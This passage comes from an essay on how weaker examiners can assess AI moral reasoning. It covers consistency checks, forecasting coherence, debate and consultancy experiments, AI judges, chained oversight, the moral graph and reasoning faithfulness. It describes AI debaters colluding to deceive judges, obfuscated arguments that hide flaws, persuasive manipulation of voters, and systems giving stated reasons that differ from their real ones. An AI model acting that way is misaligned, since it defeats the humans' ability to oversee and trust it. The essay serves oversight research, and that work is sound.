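| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they still appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), and an amateur could recognise each one as a mistake. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made the move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because White could now go for checkmate.

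More computation reduced Leela's failures, but less than proportionally. Leela rates a position by searching through possible continuations. When the researchers let it search eight times as much, failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference in ratings counted as a failure.

The researchers also replaced random sampling with an algorithm that generated new positions from those with the biggest contradictions. This adversarial search found up to nine times as many large failures, with differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% in a random sample. But it found fewer small failures than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0% for differences above 0.05).

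Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed all four checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate study that found contradictions in Stockfish's ratings when the engine looked only ten half-moves ahead. But a replication with deeper searches and positions from real games found it much more consistent. For each position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

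Many of the contradictions therefore probably came from cutting the search short, so examiners can use contradictions to find where a system needs to think harder. But it also means that they will find fewer contradictions in stronger systems.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasting, and GPT-4's forecasts strongly violated Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, in 59% of tests. That figure is now out of date, but a side experiment in the same paper still shows that a system can get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general. The researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate at which it strongly contradicted itself between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its performance on the other checks did not improve, and contradictions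 between paraphrases became slightly more common.

Later researchers have often measured inconsistency by how much money a forecaster would be certain to lose if it bet on its own forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. The forecaster should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and the guaranteed loss of 20p measures how incoherent the forecasts are.

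*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to forecasts about the stock market. Incoherence was common and often large. It was worse when the questions had more complex logical connections, even for models that did well on simpler questions. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) had already reported a strong correlation between accuracy and results on some of its checks. These findings suggest that examiners could use coherence to compare forecasters before the outcomes are known.

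The correlation is less helpful for judging a particular answer. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested models from two leading families on financial questions with known answers, varying the questions in ten ways. They found that 60% of the incorrect answers were highly consistent across the variations, so anyone relying on consistency alone would have trusted most of the mistakes.

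Training may weaken the connection further. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), training a model to avoid Dutch books almost eliminated its contradictions about negated statements. Median incoherence was 0.282 without the training and 0.0015 with it, although a separate part of the training, which rewarded accurate probabilities, was enough to lower it to 0.118. The trained model also got more facts right. But the paper warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they give extreme answers more confidently, and that the measure can't distinguish this from real coherence. A forecaster who tossed a coin to decide whether to call a statement certain or impossible, then gave its negation the opposite answer, would never lose money to a Dutch book on negation.

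### Do language models' moral choices fit any ranking?

The simplest consistency requirement for moral choices is *transitivity*. If cruelty to an animal is worse than cheating in a race, and cheating in a race is worse than mocking one's employer, then cruelty to an animal should be worse than mocking one's employer. Someone who accepts the first two judgments but thinks mocking one's employer is worse than cruelty to an animal has no consistent ranking of the three. They might also pay a little each time to swap one option for another they consider better, and end up with the option they started with and less money.

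Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 on short descriptions of wrongdoing. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six levels of severity, with one description per principle at each level.

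Seven descriptions make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model had to choose which act was worse, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then repeated all the pairs with the acts in the opposite order. This produced 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 altogether.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking weakly, with the model favouring the higher-ranked act at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also considered whether a model might be switching between several rankings, as a person torn between moral outlooks might, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

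Random choices within each pair would have fitted a ranking in only about one set in 400, so 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. But the rankings were fragile. Each model was tested at six levels of severity, giving 30 comparisons between the original and the reversed order. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the choices violated transitivity.

At the fourth level, Grok's choices gave a transitive ranking of the seven acts in both the original and the reversed order, but the two rankings differed sharply. In the original order, deliberately running over a squirrel ranked worst and eating pizza off a dead body second worst. In the reversed order, cancelling a blind date on first sight of the woman ranked worst and eating pizza off a dead body ranked least bad.

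If examiners present every pair in the order of one fixed list, a model that always picks the first act will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, whatever the acts are. Examiners can detect this only by reversing the pairs, so they need to check both the ranking and whether the answers change with the order.

Averaging can also create a ranking that was never there. In this invented example, a model compares three acts, A, B and C, in two sets of questions:

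| Chance of judging | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set reverses all three comparisons. Yet the averages give a consistent ranking, with A worst, then C, then B.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. They say that none of these average rankings matched the model's ranking in any individual set. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity. Averaging can still mislead, and researchers routinely average moral answers. A reader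 who saw only the averages would have credited Gemini with a moral outlook that it did not show in any set.

The models had to answer without reasoning first, because the researchers needed the probabilities the models assigned to the first word of the reply. Current models usually reason before answering a hard question, which may make their choices more stable or less. Some changes in ranking across levels of severity may be sensible, since a serious act of disloyalty can be worse than a trivial act of cruelty. A change that comes only from the order of presentation is much harder to defend, though order affects people's moral judgments too.

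Earlier studies point in a similar direction. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's choice about whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) gave 39 models 161 rounds of constrained choices about five moral questions, then tested whether each model's choices were closer than random ones to those of someone with stable preferences. Seven models passed at the 5% level. About two would have passed by luck, so there was probably some real structure in the models' choices. But one of the seven was among the smallest models in Meta's Llama family, so passing evidently doesn't take much moral sophistication.

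### Three checks on a system that allocates treatment

Suppose an AI system must decide which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug. The drug would raise Anna's chance of survival from 20% to 70% and David's from 30% to 60%. The system gives the dose to Anna. Its full argument is too complicated for the hospital's ethics committee to follow, but the committee can run three checks.

| Check | What the committee does | What should happen | What would count as a violation |
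|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant names | Swaps the names and leaves the medical details in place | David, who now has the better prospects, gets the dose | Anna gets it both times |
| Reversed order | Describes David first | Anna still gets the dose | Whoever comes first gets it |
| One more victim | Compares a plan that denies treatment to three patients with one that denies it to the same three and a fourth, to nobody's benefit | The system doesn't prefer the second plan | It rates the second plan higher |

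GPT-3.5 made inconsistent decisions when Fluri and colleagues asked it to decide on bail in 2023. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

The committee would have to allow for ties. A system that rates two patients' claims as equal might reasonably choose between them at random, so a different choice the second time wouldn't be evidence of an error. The committee could instead ask the system for its probability of choosing each patient.

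The committee would also need a lot of cases. If the system contradicted itself once in 10,000 pairs, roughly as often as Leela contradicted itself by a wide margin on forced moves, the committee would need about 30,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one contradiction. A computer can swap names and reverse the order, so 30,000 pairs is feasible for those checks. When cases differ in more interesting ways, a person needs to confirm that the expected relation holds. An adversarial search would reduce the number of pairs needed, but it might lead the committee to strange cases that it judges less reliably.

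### When are two moral cases alike?

Deciding that two ethical cases are alike is a moral judgment, whereas the rules of chess determine which positions are equivalent. The system may have better moral judgment than the people who decide which cases are alike.

Even the simple checks rely on assumptions. Names can indicate a patient's sex, which can affect how well a drug works, and a system might assume that patients are listed in the order they arrived. The committee can deal with both problems by stating each patient's sex and saying that the order is random. Another check assumes that denying treatment to a fourth patient for nobody's benefit is worse. If the fourth was the only one due to be treated, some egalitarians would say that treating nobody is better in one respect, because it is more equal. Few would say that it is better overall, so the check is still a good one, but it does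 not rely on logic alone.

van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provides a harder case. Four models judged everyday dilemmas in several versions, making 129,156 judgments in all. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story came from a different point of view. One might call this a contradiction, since the underlying conflict is the same. But people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what they did wrong, and a wise listener might make allowances for that. The flips don't show whether the models were doing anything so sensible. Unstable verdicts were concentrated in the ambiguous dilemmas, where a small consideration could reasonably tip the balance.

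The same doubt applies to *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), in which Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum asked three small open models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They gave the models three versions of a question for each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The rate of contradiction within a single school ranged from negligible to 78%. However, the versions were meant to bring out slightly different moral tensions, so a good deontologist might answer them differently. Some of the contradictions may therefore result from differences between the questions.

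A system that reasons better than its examiners could see differences between cases that they have never thought of. Suppose two patients have equally serious infections and equal chances of recovery, and the system gives an antibiotic to one but refuses it to the other. A committee that had never heard of antibiotic resistance would judge these decisions inconsistent. But the system might have noticed that treating the second patient would probably breed resistant bacteria, which would kill other people later.

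The committee can respond by asking the system what the difference is. If it mentions resistance, the committee can investigate whether resistance exists and decide whether it should count. The committee can also test whether the system applies the distinction by writing new pairs of patients, some that differ in the risk of resistance and some that don't, and presenting them in fresh sessions where the system can't see its earlier explanation. If the system invented the difference to excuse an inconsistent answer, its new choices will probably not follow it. A system choosing at random would match the stated rule in all ten new pairs only about once in a thousand attempts.

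The committee has to write the new pairs after hearing the explanation. Any set of past choices fits some sufficiently complicated rule, so a clever system could find one that makes its old answers look principled. It will have a harder time finding one that also fits cases it hasn't seen.

This reply works well when people can understand the difference once they hear about it. If the system names a concept that no human has, the committee can ask it to sort new cases by that concept in one session and to allocate treatment in another. As with the colour-blind person and the shuffled cards, agreement between the two sessions would show that the distinction is stable, but not that it matters morally. The system might also apply a stable rule for a reason other than the one it gives.

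### When plausible principles contradict each other

In population ethics, even a perfect reasoner would have to fail some checks that look reasonable. The following case adapts an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The numbers stand for how well each person's life goes, and a life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 |
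| B | The same 100 people at 101, and 10,000 more at 1 | 20,100 |
| C | The same 10,100 people as in B, all at 3 | 30,300 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A would be better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. By transitivity, C is then better than A. This is the repugnant conclusion again, but most of us think A is better than C.

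A transitivity check would correctly flag anyone who accepted all three comparisons, because they can't all be true if "better than" is transitive. The check doesn't show which comparison to give up. Totalists accept that C is better than A, while critical-level theorists can deny that B is better than A. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have questioned whether "better than" is always transitive.

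The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems that generalize the problem. In each, he takes a few conditions on how to rank populations, all of them hard to deny, and proves that no ranking can satisfy them all. If examiners turned every one of those conditions into a check, no test-taker could pass all the checks.

A violation proves an error under Fluri and colleagues' method only if P guarantees Q. Examiners can't be sure of that for a condition on one of Arrhenius's lists, because they know that at least one condition on the list must be false. A system that violates a condition may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly worked out which condition is false.

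Examiners can still ask which condition the system rejects and check whether it rejects the same one elsewhere. If it denies that B is better than A on the grounds that adding lives barely worth living makes things worse, it shouldn't recommend a policy whose only effect would be to add such lives. If it rejects one condition in an abstract question and a different one in a question about family policy, and can't name a relevant difference between the two questions, it probably has no settled view.

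The method also assumes that each question has a true answer. Error theorists deny this for moral questions, and for them an inconsistent set of moral answers is no more false than a consistent one. But they could still object to a system that gave the dose to whichever patient came first on the list. Consistency is valuable whether or not there are moral facts, because people who rely on the system need to know what it will do.

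### What a consistent system can still get wrong

A system that always gave the last dose to the tallest patient would pass every check on names and order, and its choices would be transitive. Lind's C-score has the same weakness, because someone who consistently prefers the worse arguments can score well. Consistency also wouldn't show whether a system was only imitating good moral reasoning. Detecting imitation requires a different kind of test, an adversarial one.

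A bad rule may still be hard to keep consistent with everything else a system says. Suppose a system says that patients' treatment should depend on their physical appearance, but elsewhere says that appearance shouldn't matter. Examiners can find the contradiction by comparing the two claims. But a system with consistently misanthropic views could lack the second principle and so avoid the contradiction.

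A better reply is to include some cases whose answers people already know. Suppose everyone agrees that one plan for rationing the drug is unacceptable, and a second plan treats all the same people at least as badly and one of them worse. The second plan is then unacceptable too, even if nobody has considered it before, and a system that approves of it has got that answer wrong. Examiners can link cases in this way to extend confident judgments to some unfamiliar cases.

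A chain of comparisons can only reach so far, because each link depends on people's judgment that one case is at least as bad as another. If each link is 95% likely to be sound, independently of the others, there is only about a 60% chance that all the links in a chain of ten are sound. The chain also has to start from something people know. It can quite easily reach a new plan for rationing drugs, but there may be no chain we could check that reaches a question only the system understands.

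## Can weaker judges assess stronger moral arguments if they are given help?

Consistency checks can expose errors in an argument that judges can't follow, but judges with help might be able to follow more of it. AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of how people, or weaker AI systems that people trust, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Someone could split the argument into pieces small enough to check, a rival AI system could argue against it, or a weaker AI system could judge it on people's behalf.

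### Splitting an argument into parts

A committee that can't read a 10,000-step argument for a new kidney rule could give each step to a different person. One person might check whether a survival figure matches the transplant register, and another whether step 812 follows from steps 810 and 811. The committee would accept the argument if every step passed.

This assumes that an argument is good whenever all its steps are, and that people can judge a step without seeing the rest. But "patient" might mean everyone on the waiting list in step 40 and only people who have had a transplant in step 9,000, and nobody who saw just one of those steps would notice. William Saunders and colleagues tried something like this in 2020, with judges who each saw a single step of an argument. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the judges caught some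 invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues work out when checking parts would justify accepting a claim, even if the person checking doesn't know how the AI system reached it. They borrow from *interactive proofs*, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

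In their main example, an AI system claims that its conference schedule has no clashes. Before asking it anything, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example, that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then draws a requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, compares them with the original records, and repeats. She rejects the schedule if any check fails.

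Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Each draw has a 1% chance of hitting it, and nothing the system says can change that. If the organiser also carries out only 90% of checks properly, the chance that a bad schedule passes a given check is at most

1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

She needs 332 passes in a row to bring a bad schedule's chance of passing every check below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and be more reliable. Random checks work much better when each one is likely to catch an error. When two large tables of numbers are multiplied, a standard random test catches any wrong answer at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five times, or slightly more after allowing for human error.

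This works only if the claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout the review. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system answers. The person must carry out the checks with a known minimum reliability, even if the system words its answers to make that harder. When the claim is true, an honest system must usually give answers good enough to pass. There must also be time for enough checks.

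Longer reviews also make it more likely that true claims will be rejected, since each extra check is another chance for the organiser to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser gets 90% of checks right, the guaranteed minimum chance that a good schedule passes all 332 is practically zero. For some kinds of claim, any review long enough to catch the false ones is too long to reliably accept the true ones.

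Zhang and colleagues have not tested their method on people, but they report simulations in which one language model questioned another. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been told to defend. On a harder exam, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones and only 25% of the right ones without any revision. A stronger pair did better on the same exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones, again without any revision. The questioners chose their own questions and didn't follow the prescribed checks, so the results are weak evidence about the theory. But they suggest that questioning a system is not much use when the subject is too difficult for the questioner.

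### Debate and consultancy

A rival AI system may be better than a random draw at choosing which steps are worth checking. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Researchers who use debate for training reward the system that wins.

One system might defend a 10,000-step argument for the kidney rule. Its opponent might point out that step 4,312 uses survival figures for patients under 50, although the rule applies to everyone. The defender then has to answer this objection, and the judge only has to look at step 4,312.

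Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. The judge can ask the system about anything, but nobody tells the judge what it has left out. Consultancy is closer than debate to how people ordinarily ask a chatbot for advice.

Debate relies on the assumption that a flaw in an argument is easier to show than to hide. If so, a system that lies to the judge can expect an equally capable opponent to expose it, so honesty is the better strategy. The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge then matters less, because both debaters have the same advantage over the judge. The debaters must also really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) points out that two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

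The assumption can fail when arguments are long. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 100 steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be true. Its opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. The opponent can point out that 100 such steps have only a 37% chance of all being true, but any step the judge checks will probably look fine. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest debater may need one too. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to reduce it.

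In ethics, this can happen even with a short argument. Philosophers still disagree about which step, if any, to reject in Parfit's short argument leading to the repugnant conclusion. A debater who opposed the conclusion could name a step to reject, but might not be able to show the judge that it was the faulty one.

### People as judges of debates

In some early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate beat consultancy. When the judge could see everything, the advantage was smaller or disappeared. So some of the benefit probably came from giving the judge information rather than from helping the judge weigh an argument.

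In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Across all conditions, 507 people took part, and the researchers ran similar experiments with AI judges.

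| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, debate and then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
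| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's judgments improved after they read a debate, but their final accuracy of 57.6% was still poor, since guessing would get 50%. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started below chance. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be luck. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that reading a debate helps than that it helps more than consultancy.

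Combining several people's judgments produced the best human result. Discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, and participants were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after it. Confident judges were right more often. Among human judges in the debate and discussion conditions, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Examiners could rely only on confident verdicts, although that would leave many questions undecided.

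The questions also required fairly short, simple reasoning. They were hard because few people know the facts. Learning that supersonic airliners existed is much easier for a judge than weighing 10,000 steps of reasoning. In addition, no outside experts had verified the statements.

### Weaker AI systems as judges

There aren't enough human judges to assess every answer an AI system gives, so researchers would like weaker AI systems to do much of the judging. This assumes that the weaker system is trustworthy, can assess arguments it couldn't have produced, and doesn't share the blind spots of the system it is judging.

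In Carro and colleagues' study, debate did not consistently help the AI judges. Most of the larger models already knew the facts, so they had little room to improve. The researchers therefore also instructed models to start from a true or false belief about the topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but barely changed GPT-5.2's. The smallest models, including Gemma, sometimes got much worse after reading the arguments.

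When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel of judges, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The evidence for this is weak, because the copies had been told what to believe and may have held on to the false beliefs more firmly. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, judges in the minority were more likely to switch from wrong to right (27.8%) than from right to wrong (11.1%). Examiners who want several AI judges therefore have some reason to choose different models rather than copies of one.

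In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. Unlike most debaters, the critic could take whichever side it judged correct. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

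The gains below are in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some reasoning of its own rather than summarising what it was told.

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
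|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. These two conditions plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five pairs are too few to establish this, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Examiners can test both conditions before they rely on a judge, at least where they know the answers.

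Exchanging rebuttals made very little difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who also saw the rebuttals. One independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit. Rebuttals might matter more for training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test, or for questions where the critic's objection is misleading.

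A very capable system might be too far ahead of any judge we trust. One response is to build a chain, in which a trusted system judges a slightly stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues estimated how well this would work, measuring the gap between systems in Elo points, the chess rating in which a player 400 points behind can expect to win about 1 game in 11. In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were better at finding the truth, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging for debate, although on one of the study's four sets of questions neither debaters nor judges improved much.

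They then used curves fitted to these results to calculate the chance that a whole chain would succeed. For a gap of 400 points, the chance was 51.7% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other oversight games, such as spotting harmful code. The chances fall further as the gap grows. These figures are only rough projections from models current in early 2025, but a method that fails about half the time would be a poor basis for trusting a superintelligent system.

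### What carries over to moral questions?

All of these experiments scored the judges against known answers. Contested moral questions have no known answers, so Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees. Even if moral realists are right that such questions have true answers, the guarantees wouldn't apply, because nobody knows of a check with a fixed chance of exposing a false moral claim.

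However, much of a moral argument is factual or logical. The case for the kidney rule depends on survival figures and on whether each conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and a critic can help a judge check both. Even some claims about fairness, such as the claim that a rule ignores patients' names, would suit random checks.

The dispute may come down to whether a year of life counts equally whoever lives it. The debaters can show the judge what each answer implies. One might point out that counting years equally favours the young, and the other that ignoring years could mean giving a kidney to someone with a month to live. Knowing these implications helps the judge but doesn't settle the question, so the judge still has to rely on their own values to decide.

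Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a debating system for topics where a better argument could in principle defeat any position, which is where they think debate is most valuable. Users choose which ethical and logical systems the adjudicating model should apply, and they report that this choice determines the overall direction of the debate. They treat the adjudicator's values as a setting to study, but for examiners the influence of those values is a serious problem, because a system could lose marks for disagreeing with the judge's ethics rather than for arguing badly.

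The debaters' values may also affect the outcome. Carro and colleagues found in earlier work on subjective questions that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. If moral debates work the same way, the winning side may be the one that the debaters' training favoured.

Some formal work on debate gets around the lack of known correct answers by letting human judgments define what is correct. It treats a question as a long calculation in which some steps require a human judgment, and debate can expose a wrong result by asking people for only a few of those judgments. A constructivist might find this attractive, since it resembles asking what people would conclude if they had time to consider everything. A realist would object that it counts shared human mistakes as correct answers. The method also requires people to answer each small question, which they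 can't do if the question depends on a concept they lack.

Researchers could test whether debate helps with moral arguments without deciding who is right about abortion or population ethics. They could take arguments on both sides of a dispute, plant a false statistic in some and a shift in the meaning of a word in others, and measure whether judges find more of the planted flaws when a critic helps. They should include judges who agree and disagree with the conclusion, as Carro and colleagues did with true and false beliefs. Debate would be much more useful if it helped people find flaws in arguments they agreed with. But a good result would only show that debate helps with flaws the researchers could recognise themselves.

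### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked members of the public which values were wiser than others, without an answer key. They wanted to find values that could guide an AI system's behaviour.

They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to when replying. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time they had made a similar choice. It summarized each interview on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

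GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants read the stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because it clarifies what was really important about the other. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

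The arrows were mostly consistent, with only one small cycle, and 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The researchers ranked the values using Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from values that many other arrows point to. As more people took part, "Informed Autonomy", a value from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top under this ranking but slipped slightly when the researchers just counted votes. So participants may be able to recognise wisdom that comes from an experience they haven't had, although this is only one value.

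Klingefjord and colleagues hope that something like the moral graph could guide the most powerful AI models, including in situations that no human has faced. There are good reasons to doubt that the method would also work on a superintelligent system's own values. In that case, the system would propose a value that nobody had thought of and tell a story about someone who came to hold it, and people would vote on whether that person had become wiser.

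The researchers had GPT-4 write stories that made each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard only one side, much like judges in a consultancy. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases. AI systems can already out-persuade expert debaters, and a superintelligent storyteller would presumably be far more persuasive than GPT-4. One remedy would be to show some participants a story in which the transition runs the other way. If majorities approved of both stories, their votes would reflect how the stories were told.

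A superintelligent system's values might also be many steps away from ours. The ranking assumes that if B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seems to hold for at least one step. But a series of steps that each look like an improvement can lead to an outcome that almost nobody wants, as with Parfit's populations. Examiners would have to ask people about the overall change as well as each step, and if the answers conflicted, they would face the old question of which to believe.

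Even a perfectly run vote would only show which values people find wiser after reading about them. A constructivist can count that as evidence about what is right, provided the system hasn't manipulated anyone. For a realist, the result is only as reliable as the voters' judgment, and the sorting experiments with Kohlberg's statements suggest that people find it hardest to rank reasoning more advanced than their own.

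### How far does the help reach?

Help is most promising when an argument's only difficulty is its length. A critic can point the judge to a wrong figure in step 4,312, and the judge can check it without reading the other steps. But the critic has to find the flaw first. If an argument's weakness is spread across hundreds of slightly doubtful steps, or comes from a moral judgment that both debaters overlook, the judge may be no better off.

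Judges can also benefit from help with arguments that people could not have found but can appreciate once someone explains them. They already understand the explanation, so they need a critic to point out its flaws. One independent criticism may be enough if the critic is good and the judges check the criticism.

When people can't follow an argument even after an explanation, help is better at showing them that its conclusion is wrong than that it is right. In Carlsmith's example of the million bots, an opponent might find one bot that told a user a plain lie, which the judge could understand and use to conclude that the system was wrong to call the interaction honest. If the opponent found nothing, the judge would learn only that a capable opponent had looked and failed, which is some reassurance if the opponent really wanted to succeed.

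When an argument depends on a concept that humans lack, a human judge could watch two AI systems debate it for years without learning which was right. A weaker AI judge might grasp the concept, but people would then have to trust that judge on a matter they couldn't check. Debate is more useful when people understand a value but reject it, because it can show them what the value implies and which premises it depends on. Someone who still finds the repugnant conclusion repugnant after hearing both sides may have understood the arguments correctly.

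## How can one tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

A critic can help a judge decide whether an argument is good, but the system that wrote it may have reached its verdict some other way. Suppose the hospital's system refuses a kidney to a 70-year-old and explains, correctly, that a younger patient would gain more years of life. It could give the same explanation even if it had chosen by postcode. The ethics committee could detect this only in a case where postcode and years of life favoured different patients.

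Kohlberg's interview uses a person's justification as evidence of how that person thinks. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. People's explanations are not perfectly faithful, as Rest and Haidt both argued, but there are further reasons to doubt a language model's.

### Why a good justification is weak evidence

Until recently, only people could give sensible answers to almost any question. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Descartes considered this ability the one reliable outward sign of thought. Language models make this sign less reliable because they learn from text by people who had reasons for what they wrote. A model can reproduce the form of those reasons without basing its decisions on them. Freire and colleagues compare our tendency to see a mind behind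 such text to seeing faces in clouds.

Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and its real ones. Developers commonly reward models for answers that raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of appeals to human rights and universal principles. A model can learn to make these appeals whether or not the principles affect its choices.

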